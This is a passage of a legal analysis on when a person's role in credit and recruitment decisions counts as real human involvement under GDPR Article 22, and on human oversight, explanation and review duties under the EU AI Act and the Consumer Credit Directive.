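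The Future of Privacy Forum discusses the case alongside two others, about Dutch applicants for gun licences and a Portuguese university's use of software to monitor students during exams. It concludes that involving a person with the power and competence to decide may not be enough to avoid Article 22. The person also needs clear instructions or training on when and why to follow the system's recommendation. Without them, a counsellor who disagrees with an estimate has little basis for doing so except a feeling that it is wrong.

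In December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied that judgment and set aside the lower court's ruling. It held that the estimate could itself be the automated decision if it played a determining role in how counsellors grouped jobseekers. The counsellors' final say did not rule this out, so the lower court had to establish how far they relied on the estimate.

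The case goes further than SCHUFA because the AMS used its own estimates, not another organisation's. If the same reasoning applies within a single organisation, a bank that scores applicants itself cannot avoid Article 22 merely by having an employee confirm each result.

### Four clerks

Return to the bank, and suppose that its software recommends refusing a loan and a clerk makes the final decision.

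The first clerk is allowed to override the software but has never done so. This looks like the routine application of profiles that the guidelines describe, but the record alone does not prove it, because the software may be accurate or the bank may send this clerk only clear cases. Whether the clerk's part counts as human involvement depends largely on what the clerk does with a file before agreeing with the software.

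The second clerk has two minutes for each file, or 240 files in an eight-hour shift. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that no single amount of time is right for every decision. Two minutes may be enough to notice that a misplaced comma has greatly inflated a debt, but they are unlikely to be enough to judge whether someone with an irregular income can repay €10,000. In the Austrian energy case, the data protection authority assumed 30 minutes for a manual credit check. A lender that uses such a figure to argue that human decisions are too expensive would struggle to claim elsewhere that its clerks decide properly in two minutes.

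The third clerk studies the application independently and reaches the same conclusion as the software. The applicant has had a human judgment, because the clerk would have approved the loan if the file had supported it. On a literal reading of the guidelines, this clerk has no "actual influence on the result", because the bank would have refused the loan anyway. That reading cannot be right, since a decision would then count as human only if the clerk disagreed with the software. Under the Dutch draft too, a thorough analysis at the end of the process can be meaningful.

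The fourth clerk sees the score first. People tend to hold on to the first figure they see (anchoring), and the Dutch authority warns that a label such as "potential fraudster" can influence everything that follows. Seeing the score first does not automatically make the decision solely automated, because the clerk can still reject the score, but it leaves the bank with more to prove. The bank could avoid much of that burden by having clerks record a provisional view before they see the score.

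### What agreement can and cannot prove

The override rate is the share of machine recommendations that the responsible person does not follow. Suppose a bank clerk's override rate over 500 files is zero. To interpret this, the bank needs to know how often the clerk would decide differently from the software without seeing its recommendation.

If the clerk would disagree in 4% of files, one would expect about 20 disagreements in 500. If the files are independent, the probability of none is 0.96 to the power of 500, which is practically zero. The clerk must be changing their mind in response to the recommendations. Some of those changes may be justified, for instance where the software found a debt the clerk missed, but the bank should be able to explain why the software was apparently right every time.

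If the clerk would disagree in only one file in 1,000, the probability of 500 straight agreements is about 61%, so the same record would be unremarkable. Small samples are weak evidence in either case, because even a clerk who would disagree in 4% of files has a 44% chance of agreeing with the software in all 20 files of a sample.

A bank can find the missing figure by periodically testing staff without the system's help, as the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises data processing by EU institutions, suggests in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The checklist also suggests planting errors in the system's output and measuring how accurately and quickly staff respond. If a bank plants 50 obvious errors and its clerks catch 45, they are evidently reading the files, but if they catch only three, their formal power to override the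 system means little. The bank must correct any planted errors the clerks miss before they affect a real applicant.

Much of what the EDPS recommends in its checklist would also help a court, although the EDPS does not present it as a test of legal compliance. A log could show how long a clerk had a file open and which documents the clerk viewed. Neither proves that the clerk was thinking about the file, since it can stay open while the clerk does something else. But if a clerk closed a 30-page application after 15 seconds, the bank will find it hard to claim that the clerk considered all the relevant data.

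A higher override rate is not always better. The EDPS warns that a system that needs frequent human correction may be too badly designed to use. If a bank set its clerks a target of overriding 5% of decisions, they could also meet it with meaningless overrides in harmless cases. The reasons clerks record for their overrides are more useful than the override rate.

What happens to clerks who override the software also matters. If a clerk approves a loan against the software's advice and the borrower defaults, the bank can blame the clerk. If the clerk accepts a mistaken refusal, the applicant goes elsewhere and the bank may never learn that they would have repaid. So a clerk who wants to avoid trouble will follow the software, even with unlimited time and full legal authority. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recognises that punishing mistakes discourages staff from challenging an algorithm.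 Clerks' appraisals, bonuses and disciplinary records could therefore be as revealing as the log of their decisions.

### The nominal human

If a person's part in a decision counts as human involvement, the controller needs no exception and does not have to provide a review. It can also argue that the GDPR's special duty to explain the logic of automated decisions does not apply. The GDPR's other rules, including those on fairness and accuracy, still apply, but they do not entitle the applicant to have a person decide.

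This gives the controller a reason to add a person who changes nothing. In the Austrian energy case, the authority estimated that checking the decisions would take 3,000 working hours a month. Two-minute checks would have taken 200, a little more than one full-time job. If the short checks also took the decisions outside Article 22, few businesses would pay for the longer ones.

An applicant can be worse off when a clerk is only nominally involved in a bank's automated refusals than when the bank automates them openly. A bank that openly relies on the contract exception must reconsider a refusal if the applicant asks. With a nominal clerk, nobody exercises judgment before the refusal, and the applicant gets no right to request human review afterwards unless somebody exposes the arrangement. Levitina points out that controllers might not tell people about automation they regard as outside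 Article 22, which makes a breach practically impossible to detect.

Human review can be ineffective even when an organisation isn't trying to avoid the law. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) describes a British police force that used software to assess suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions about custody and rehabilitation but frequently followed the software. The EDPS argues that if a person accepts a result mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, which some researchers call "quasi-automation". It recommends that organisations treat a system as automated by default if their staff rely on it heavily. The EDPS expressly presents this as practical advice rather than an interpretation of the law, but organisations that followed it would gain much less from adding a nominal reviewer.

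After SCHUFA, a credit agency can no longer avoid the rules on automated decisions by relying on a clerk's involvement at the bank if the bank draws strongly on the agency's score. The Austrian jobseeker ruling supports the same result where an organisation uses its own score, but SCHUFA's answer refers to a "third party", so courts in other countries may apply it only where one organisation uses another's score. Even then, a clerk whose part is only token would not count as human involvement under the guidelines' test.

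SCHUFA leaves open whether a clerk who does some real work counts as human involvement. A bank might have its clerks study 100 difficult files a month and confirm another 900 refusals at a glance. The 100 files would make good evidence in court, but they would not show how the bank treated the other 900 applicants. Each of those applicants would need to show, or persuade an authority to find out, what the clerk did with their own file.

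Recruitment may be the next area where authorities look for this evidence. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the EDPB has chosen automated hiring decisions as the subject of its 2027 coordinated enforcement action. The question about the bank's clerks also applies to recruiters who can reject a candidate with one click. An employer that has never recorded how often, or why, its recruiters disagree with the software will have little evidence of their involvement beyond their job descriptions.

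## What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The recruitment software an employer uses is usually designed by another company. The AI Act therefore divides responsibility for human oversight between that company, as provider, and the employer, as deployer. For recruitment tools, the duties of both begin in December 2027.

The amendment that set this date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change the wording of Article 14 (on design) or Article 26 (on use). It replaced Article 4, on AI literacy, and eased part of Article 27, on assessing the impact on fundamental rights. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must also specify where makers of AI-based products, such as medical devices, can omit some of the Act's requirements because other safety laws already give equivalent protection. These exemptions can cover Article 14, but they are not available for stand-alone systems such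 as recruitment tools.

### Designing a system that people can oversee

RGPD's *Human oversight* reproduces all five paragraphs of Article 14. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their user interfaces, so that people can oversee the systems effectively while they are in use. For example, if software that ranks job applicants emails rejections by itself and shows the employer only a monthly total, no recruiter can catch a bad rejection, and the design probably fails this requirement.

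Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In recruitment the main risk is discrimination. The paragraph covers risks from using a system for its intended purpose and from reasonably foreseeable misuse, in particular risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. A provider therefore cannot rely on recruiters to correct a poor ranking tool.

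The Act defines both terms broadly. In the amended text compiled by Osborne Clarke, a system's intended purpose depends partly on the provider's promotional and sales materials. A company that advertises its tool as a way to screen 400 applicants in ten minutes will struggle to argue that it meant recruiters to read every application. Reasonably foreseeable misuse includes use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. If busy recruiters predictably treat an advisory ranking as final, the provider probably has to account for that in the system's design.

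Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, such as a screen that shows an application before its rank. It can also, or instead, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second recruiter read a sample of rejections. The provider has a financial reason to prefer measures the deployer carries out, because adding an instruction to a manual costs much less than redesigning the system.

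Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable the people overseeing the system to do:

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor its operation. A recruiter should be able to notice, for example, that the tool has started to rank everyone from one university low.
- Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.
- Interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 might mean that an applicant has an 80% chance of doing well in the job, or that the applicant outranks 80% of the others.
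- Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in the system's operation, or stop it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

The provider has to enable these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate". A stop button has an obvious use on a robot, but for a ranking tool, stopping in a safe state might mean that no rejections go out until someone has looked at the queue.

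The AI Act requires little of providers on automation bias. They must enable overseers to remain aware of the bias but need not show that overseers resist it, so a warning on the login screen might be enough. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the division of responsibility for mitigating the bias as asymmetric. The Act mentions it in a design rule for providers, yet deployers control many of the conditions that make it worse, such as workloads and targets.

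Paragraph 5 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database, as face recognition cameras in a railway station do. Unlocking a phone with one's face doesn't count, because the phone only checks whether the user is its owner. A deployer must not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

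This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception could remove the double check where it matters most.

### What "effectively" leaves open

The Act does not define effective oversight. A provider might take it to mean that a competent recruiter with enough time could notice a bad ranking and change it, and can point to paragraph 1, which requires only that people *can* oversee the system. An inspector might want evidence that recruiters using the tool actually do so, and can point to paragraph 2 on minimising risk, since oversight does not minimise risk if recruiters never catch a bad ranking.

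Even good evidence may leave it unclear whether oversight is effective. Suppose the tool wrongly places 20 of 400 applicants below the cutoff. In a test, recruiters move up 12 of the 20, but also 15 applicants whom the tool had correctly placed below the cutoff. They correct 60% of the tool's errors but add more errors than they remove. Whether this oversight is effective depends on how one weighs excluding a good applicant against including a weak one, and the Act does not specify how to weigh them.

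*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives Article 14 as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address. For a hiring system, a checklist can confirm that an override button exists, but the provider needs an experiment with real recruiters, realistic applications and known errors to find out whether recruiters use it well. The result may not hold for an employer whose recruiters have half as much time to review each application.

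The Act also doesn't specify how closely the overseer must be involved in each decision. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal analysis from In Principle, takes three models from the ethics guidelines that an EU expert group drafted in 2019. A human "in the loop" takes part in each decision, a human "on the loop" monitors an automated process as it runs, and a human "in command" decides whether and when to use the system. In the analysis's example of the last model, a company lets software decide on pay rises and checks only that the overall results meet a set level of parity.

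The Act expressly imposes only the first of these models, and only for remote biometric identification. A recruitment tool could therefore satisfy Article 14 even if it rejects applicants without anyone reading their applications. Those rejections would still be solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, so the employer would need to rely on one of that article's exceptions.

### What the employer has to do

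Article 26 requires the employer to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not define support, but for a recruiter it would have to include enough time to read the applications. If the employer controls the tool's input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose.

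The employer has to monitor how the tool operates and, where relevant, inform the provider. If the employer has reason to think that following the instructions may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the market surveillance authority and suspend use. It must also report serious incidents. Under the definition in Osborne Clarke's text, these include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A ranking that unlawfully discriminates can therefore be a serious incident even if nobody is hurt.

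The tool generates logs automatically, and the employer must keep any that it controls for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The bank with the scoring software instead meets the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law, and it keeps the logs with the records that this law already requires.

Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so although the provider can write that a trained recruiter should check rejections, the employer decides how many recruiters to hire and what other work they do. This freedom cannot be unlimited, since an employer that gives one recruiter 2,000 rejections a day to check has not provided the necessary support. Whether 200 a day is too many is less clear, and the Act sets no ratio or minimum time per check.

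*In Principle* raises a more basic doubt about whether deployers have to exercise oversight at all. Read literally, Article 26(2) might only determine *who* should oversee a system if the deployer decides to have oversight. The freedom Article 26(3) gives deployers could support this reading. So could the two-person check in Article 14(5), because lawmakers expressly required human verification for one kind of system and may have meant to leave it optional for the rest.

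*In Principle* rejects this reading. Its best argument is that the provider must describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use and the deployer must follow those instructions, so the deployer must apply the measures. Article 27 also requires some deployers to describe how they implement oversight, which would make little sense if they could choose to have none. Article 26(2) seems clear enough without these arguments, since it says that deployers "shall assign" oversight to competent people, and an employer that assigns nobody has not complied. However, if the provider's instructions do not cover oversight, the employer must still appoint someone but has no indication of what that person should do.

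### AI literacy and the impact assessment

The duty to support AI literacy in Article 4 already applies, and it covers every AI system, high-risk or not. It concerns a company's own staff and anyone else who operates AI systems for it. Providers and deployers have to consider what these people already know, the context in which they will use the system and whom they will use it on. A course for recruiters should therefore cover what a bad ranking can do to an applicant as well as how the software works. *The Deployment of an AI System*, a training text on an EU website, recommends measuring what staff know before designing a course, and updating the course as technology and law change.

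The law firm Cooley concludes that the 2026 amendment reduces what organisations have to prove but leaves the substance of the duty in place. The amendment does not lower the standard in Article 26. A recruiter assigned by an employer to oversee a high-risk tool must still have the necessary competence, which under the Act's preamble includes an adequate level of AI literacy. A one-hour webinar for all staff might satisfy Article 4 and still leave the recruiter unqualified to oversee the tool.

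Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The bank and the public employment office must therefore do an assessment, but an ordinary private employer with a recruitment tool need not.

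The deployer must describe, among other things, who the system will affect, the specific risks of harm to them, how it will implement human oversight in line with the instructions, and what it will do if the risks materialise. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Since the 2026 amendment, a deployer that has already covered some of this in a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR can refer to that assessment or copy parts of it. The European Commission's AI Office must supply a template questionnaire.

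The effect of the oversight item may depend on that questionnaire. Every bank will answer yes if asked only whether it has assigned competent staff. Questions about how many files each credit officer reviews in a day and who can authorise a loan against the score will give the authority information it could check later.

### One duty from design to inspection

Several parties must act before the duty to let people disregard a system's output helps an applicant. Suppose the provider of a recruitment tool does the risk analysis that Article 9 requires and finds that the tool ranks people with employment gaps lower, which disadvantages applicants who took parental leave or were ill. Retraining the model reduces the effect but does not remove it.

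The provider therefore changes the interface to flag any application that lost rank because of a gap, and to let the recruiter move the applicant up and record a reason. In the instructions for use, the provider explains the remaining risk and states that a recruiter with authority to change the ranking should read every flagged application before the employer rejects it, and that each takes about six minutes.

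An employer uses the tool for a vacancy that attracts 400 applicants, and the tool flags 60 of them. Reading the flagged applications at six minutes each would take six hours. The employer assigns a trained recruiter with full authority to change the ranking, but the recruiter has only one hour free that day, or one minute per application.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring operation. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. If a recruitment tool logs that a recruiter opened application 217 at 10:42:05 and closed it twelve seconds later without changing the rank, it does so because the provider chose to record these details. Another recruitment tool might log the ranking and the rejection but nothing about the recruiter.

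Applicant 217, who had spent two years caring for a child, complains to the national equality body. Under the AI Act as amended in 2026, the body requests documents from the market surveillance authority, which obtains them from the provider or the employer if necessary. The log shows that the recruiter closed 55 of the 60 flagged applications within 15 seconds. The provider found the risk, built a safeguard against it and told the employer how to use it. The employer ignored the instructions and did not give its recruiter the necessary support, so it has breached Article 26.

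The result could easily have been different. If the provider had written only that the employer should "ensure appropriate oversight", the employer could have said that it did, and the authority would have had to examine whether the provider had met its own duties. If the applicant had complained after eight months, the employer might already have deleted the log lawfully.

### How a provider shows that it complies

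Like the seller of credit-scoring software, the provider of the recruitment tool can do its own conformity assessment. It checks its quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. The preamble to the EU's 2026 amendment confirms that biometric systems are currently the only stand-alone systems that can involve a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess them.

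The word "effectively" gives providers little guidance when they assess their own compliance. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill this gap. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write them at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider that follows the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity. An authority that thinks the system breaches a requirement covered by the standard has to rebut this presumption.

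Providers do not have to use the standards, and a recruitment software company can assess its own compliance even if no standards exist. The company would then decide both what effective oversight means and whether its own product provides it.

### The draft standard on human oversight

The draft standard prEN 18229-1 originally covered human oversight. ISS, Serbia's standards institute, still describes it as covering logging, transparency and human oversight, but the standards committee has since split it up. Part 1, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, now covers only logging and went out for comment in May 2026. Human oversight has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, which national standards bodies published for comment that summer. Germany's standards body, DIN, published its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August and took comments until 7 October.

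The draft's table of contents is much more specific than Article 14. It lists three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Other headings cover how quickly a person has to react, overload, cases where no human could intervene in real time, and reviewing who has been assigned to oversight. One heading concerns limits on residual risk where a provider leaves measures to the deployer, which could make it harder for providers to add an instruction to the manual instead of redesigning the system. Two headings cover automation bias, one on awareness and one on testing. If the final standard requires providers to test for the bias, those who follow it will have to do more than the text of Article 14(4) requires.

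Including retrospective review in human oversight also matters for applicants. A person who reviews last month's rejections may find a fault in the tool and prevent it from recurring, but the employer will have notified the rejected applicants weeks earlier.

The standard will be less useful to employers. In *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British standards body BSI describes the draft as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The presumption of conformity also applies to the requirements for systems, so an employer cannot rely on it to show that its recruiters have enough time or authority.

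Only one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on providers' quality management systems, has completed the whole process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first to be published, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. The risk management standard, which the recruitment company would use to analyse employment gaps, is still a draft, which CEN-CENELEC submitted for comment in May (*AI Risk Management*, 2026).

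In late October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that the comment stage for the quality management standard would begin within weeks, so the remaining steps took a little under a year. At that pace, the oversight standard would take effect around the summer of 2027, a few months before the duties begin. Redesigning an interface and testing it on recruiters could easily take longer than those few months.

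CEN and CENELEC achieved this speed partly by allowing themselves to publish a standard without a final vote if the comment stage goes well. Comments then go into the next version. If they use this procedure for the oversight standard, the first version may contain weaknesses that commenters had pointed out.

### The Commission's guidelines

The Commission is also writing guidelines on high-risk systems, starting with which systems count as high-risk. It was due to publish these by 2 February 2026. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the Commission's lateness played a key role in speeding up the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*,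 the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised final guidelines by the end of 2026.

A company can use the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) to determine whether Article 14 applies to its tool, but they do not explain how to comply with it. The Commission says that separate guidelines will follow on the requirements for high-risk systems and the obligations of providers and deployers. It also notes that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

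The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to explain Article 26 in the later guidelines, which already had to cover the requirements for systems, including Article 14. Employers will have no harmonised standard to follow, so this explanation may be the first official indication of how much time and training a recruiter needs. The amendment sets no deadline for it, although the preamble calls for support "in due time". Guidance on how providers should monitor systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for recruitment tools begin.

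### Inspections and fines

Because providers mostly assess themselves, the first outside check on a recruitment tool may be an inspection after employers have started using it. A market surveillance authority can demand the technical documentation and training data, and in limited circumstances the source code. It can act against systems that breach the Act, and can also require action on a system that complies with the Act but still poses a risk.

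The 2026 amendment gives the AI Office exclusive responsibility for supervising many systems built on a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, if the same company or group developed both the model and the system. If an AI company sells a recruitment tool based on its own language model, the AI Office supervises that company. The employer that uses the tool remains under the national authority unless it belongs to the same group. In the case of applicant 217, the AI Office would then examine the flag and the instructions, and the national authority would examine the recruiter's hour. The amendment requires them to cooperate, but neither could decide the whole case alone.

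A provider that breaches Article 14, or a deployer that breaches Article 26, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, and the amendment extended this rule to somewhat larger companies known as small mid-caps. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine fell from €15 million to €3 million.

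Articles 4 and 27 are not among the provisions listed as carrying these fines, so penalties for breaching them depend on national law. *The Deployment of an AI System* points out that a good literacy programme can still reduce a company's fine for another breach. The AI Office, however, can impose fines up to the same limits for breaches of any applicable provision, listed or not. An AI company under its supervision could therefore be fined millions of euros for neglecting its staff's AI literacy, while an employer that bought the company's tool would face only the penalty set by national law.

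Member states also decide how far authorities can fine public bodies. In a country that exempts public bodies, a public employment office that assigned nobody to oversee its ranking system would break Article 26 but could not be fined.

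## One credit application under both laws

A bank does not have to run scoring software to use scores. It can send an applicant's details to a credit agency and receive a number back. Suppose the applicant for the €10,000 loan goes to such a bank and the number falls below its cut-off. The bank might use the number in any of these ways:

- A: Software refuses everyone below the cut-off.
- B: A clerk confirms each refusal and departs from the score in 2% of cases.
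- C: A clerk decides from the file and only then sees the score.

The applicant may get the same letter in each case, but what they can demand next, and from whom, depends on which of these the bank does.

### What the bank and the agency owe under Article 22

If software refuses everyone below the cut-off, the bank's refusal is a solely automated decision. The agency's score is also one under the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA judgment, because the bank draws strongly on it. The bank can rely on the contract exception if automation is necessary for the contract, but it must then offer human intervention. The agency, like KSV1870 in Austria, probably needs the applicant's explicit consent or an authorising law. An authority can order it to stop if it has neither.

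Article 22 still applies to the agency's scoring if the bank adds a clerk who departs from the score in 2% of cases, because the bank continues to refuse almost everyone below the cut-off. The bank's own refusal falls outside Article 22 only if the bank can show that the clerk plays a real part in it, and the 2% alone does not prove that.

If the bank succeeds, the agency has made a solely automated decision about the applicant, but the bank that refused the loan has not. An agency relying on a valid exception must allow a human to reconsider the score, but Article 22 does not oblige the bank to reconsider the loan. A corrected score therefore helps the applicant only if the bank agrees to reconsider the application.

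If a clerk decides from the file before seeing the score, both companies would normally fall outside Article 22, provided the clerk does not then change the decision just because of the score. Suppose the clerk provisionally approves 100 applicants whose scores turn out to be below the cut-off. If the clerk then refuses 95 of them for that reason alone, the score determined those refusals and the agency falls within Article 22 again. If the clerk refuses only five, after a low score prompted a second look that uncovered undisclosed debts, the clerk is still making the decisions. A record of the clerk's first view would help the bank prove that.

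### Why the scoring system is high-risk in every case

The AI Act does not draw these distinctions. Point 5(b) of *Annex III*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists AI systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. The European Commission says in its draft guidelines that human involvement does not affect whether a system falls within the list, because it does not change the system's purpose. A provider therefore cannot avoid the category by stating in the manual that a clerk must confirm each refusal.

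Article 6(3) exempts systems that perform minor tasks, so the clerk's role might seem to matter. The European Commission's *Article 6* lists four grounds for the exemption: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns in past decisions but does not replace or influence them without proper human review, or prepares for an assessment. An agency could try to use the second ground for a score that the clerk sees only after deciding.

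That argument fails because the exemption does not cover any system that profiles people. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, and in the SCHUFA case nobody disputed that credit scoring met it. A bank can still use the exemption for software that does not profile people, such as a tool that turns scanned payslips into text or spots duplicate applications. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) warns that companies may claim the exemption to avoid the Act's safeguards. The rule on profiling largely removes that danger for credit scoring.

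The exception in point 5(b) for detecting financial fraud leaves more room for argument. Under the Commission's draft, fraud detection must be the system's main purpose, as with a tool that looks for forged identity documents or altered bank statements. Such a tool stays outside point 5(b) even if the bank also uses its output to assess creditworthiness. A tool that flags an income as implausible for the applicant's occupation could be described as detecting fraud or as assessing creditworthiness, and its provider has a reason to call it fraud detection because that could keep it outside point 5(b).

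The draft also limits point 5(b) to essential services. Ordinary loans, mortgages and credit card limits count as essential, but premium credit cards and holiday loans do not. The provider must show that its system is intended only for non-essential services, so an agency that sells one score for all kinds of credit cannot rely on this limit. A system that only sets interest rates also falls outside point 5(b), unless it is integrated with the credit assessment.

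### The bank that buys only a number

The agency in this example built its scoring system and runs it under its own name, so it is both provider and deployer. From December 2027 it must design the system so that people can oversee it, and it must assign competent people to do so. They might notice that the system has begun to score recent immigrants too low, and correct it, but they will not read the loan file or decide who gets a loan.

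The bank may not be a deployer. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a credit agency that shares scores with a third party, which then decides on loans. The Commission treats the agency as the deployer and confirms that the system is high-risk even though somebody else uses the scores. The example concerns classification and does not settle the lender's duties. But a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI *system* under its authority, and the Act's rules on companies outside the EU refer separately to the use of a system's *output*. A bank that receives only a score seems to use the output rather than the system.

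On this reading, the bank has no duties under Article 26 for the agency's system, whether the bank's software refuses applicants or its clerk reads every file. The software that applies the cut-off is unlikely to create such duties either. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that not every automated decision-making system falls within the AI Act, and a rule that refuses anyone below a number chosen by the bank's staff is probably too simple to be an AI system. A bank could therefore automate all its refusals and have no oversight duties under the AI Act. The agency has duties over its system even though it does not see the consequences.

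The bank becomes a deployer if it runs the scoring software itself, as in the earlier examples, or feeds the agency's score into its own AI model along with income and account data. It is also a provider if it built the model. As a deployer, it must assign competent overseers in all three versions of the case. If refusals are automatic, the overseers could monitor the system without reading each application, unless the provider's instructions require more. If the bank relies on the confirming clerk for its oversight, it must give that clerk the time and authority to disagree. Having the clerk read the file first is a sensible precaution against automation bias, but the AI Act does not require it.

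### The explanation in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The applicant will usually want to know why the score was low before asking for a review. The GDPR's right of access entitles people to a copy of their personal data, including any score an agency has calculated, whether or not the lender's decision was automated. For solely automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the Court's reading of that right in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which concerned the customer refused a phone contract costing €10 a month.

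The agency had told the customer little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score it disclosed was also inconsistent with the refusal. An Austrian court had found the explanation inadequate in 2019, but the authority that had to enforce the ruling decided that the agency had done enough.

The CJEU held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the customer to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. It might be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. For example, the agency could tell the loan applicant that the score would have been above the cut-off without one missed payment in 2024.

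The agency also relied on trade secrecy, as SCHUFA had against OQ. Under the ruling, a company that raises this objection must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot replace this weighing with a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets. Secrecy is therefore a much weaker ground for refusing disclosure than it was when OQ first asked about her score.

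The right to this explanation depends on a decision being solely automated. If the bank's software refuses the loan, the applicant can ask both the bank and the agency for an explanation. If a clerk plays a real part in the decision but follows the score 98% of the time, the applicant can ask only the agency. If the clerk decides from the file before considering the score, probably neither company owes an explanation. Article 15 requires an explanation "at least" for solely automated decisions, which leaves room for a wider duty, but the Court's ruling does not go that far.

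### The explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 86*) lets a person ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, even if the decision was not solely automated. The system must be listed in Annex III, excluding critical infrastructure, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, so they do not have to prove the harm before asking.

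AlgoSoc considers Article 86 mainly valuable for decisions that are only partly automated, since it covers systems that merely advise. It would help an applicant when the clerk gave the score some weight but made a real decision. The applicant would learn what part the score played, but the article does not entitle anyone to a review.

Article 86 covers a decision "taken by the deployer" on the basis of the system's output, which causes a problem when the bank buys scores from an agency. If the agency is the only deployer, this wording does not cover the loan decision, because the bank made it. A court could treat the score as the decision, as the CJEU did in SCHUFA to close a similar gap. But Article 86 distinguishes the output from the decision based on it, so this reading would fit the text poorly.

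Article 86 also does not apply to the extent that other EU law provides the same right. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC accepts that Article 86 will not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. BEUC wants official guidelines to give deployers a short deadline for justifying any refusal to explain, because the article sets none. It also wants explanations detailed enough to support a complaint to the market surveillance authority, for instance about missing human oversight. Such explanations would usefully link the two kinds of protection, since an applicant otherwise has little chance of discovering that nobody was overseeing the system.

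The article's starting date is open to argument. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the original date as 2 August 2026. That date may still hold, because the article is in the chapter on market surveillance, separate from the postponed duties on design and use. But the article refers to high-risk systems, and the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now start in December 2027. A deployer asked for an explanation before then would probably reply that it does not yet owe one.

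### Human review under the Consumer Credit Directive

The loan applicant's most useful right is in Article 18 of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, *Obligation to assess the creditworthiness of the consumer* (European Parliament and Council, 2023), rather than in the GDPR or the AI Act. Member states must apply their national versions of the directive from 20 November 2026. If a country is late, the applicant normally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private bank.

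Article 18(8) applies whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The applicant can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The applicant can also express their point of view and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. The bank must tell the applicant about these rights and, when it rejects an application, how to contest the decision.

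This covers the automatic refusal and the confirming clerk, regardless of how carefully the clerk reads. It probably also covers the clerk who sees the score last, since the bank obtained the score as part of its assessment. The bank could reply that it had completed the assessment before the clerk saw the score, but it would then have to explain why it bought the score.

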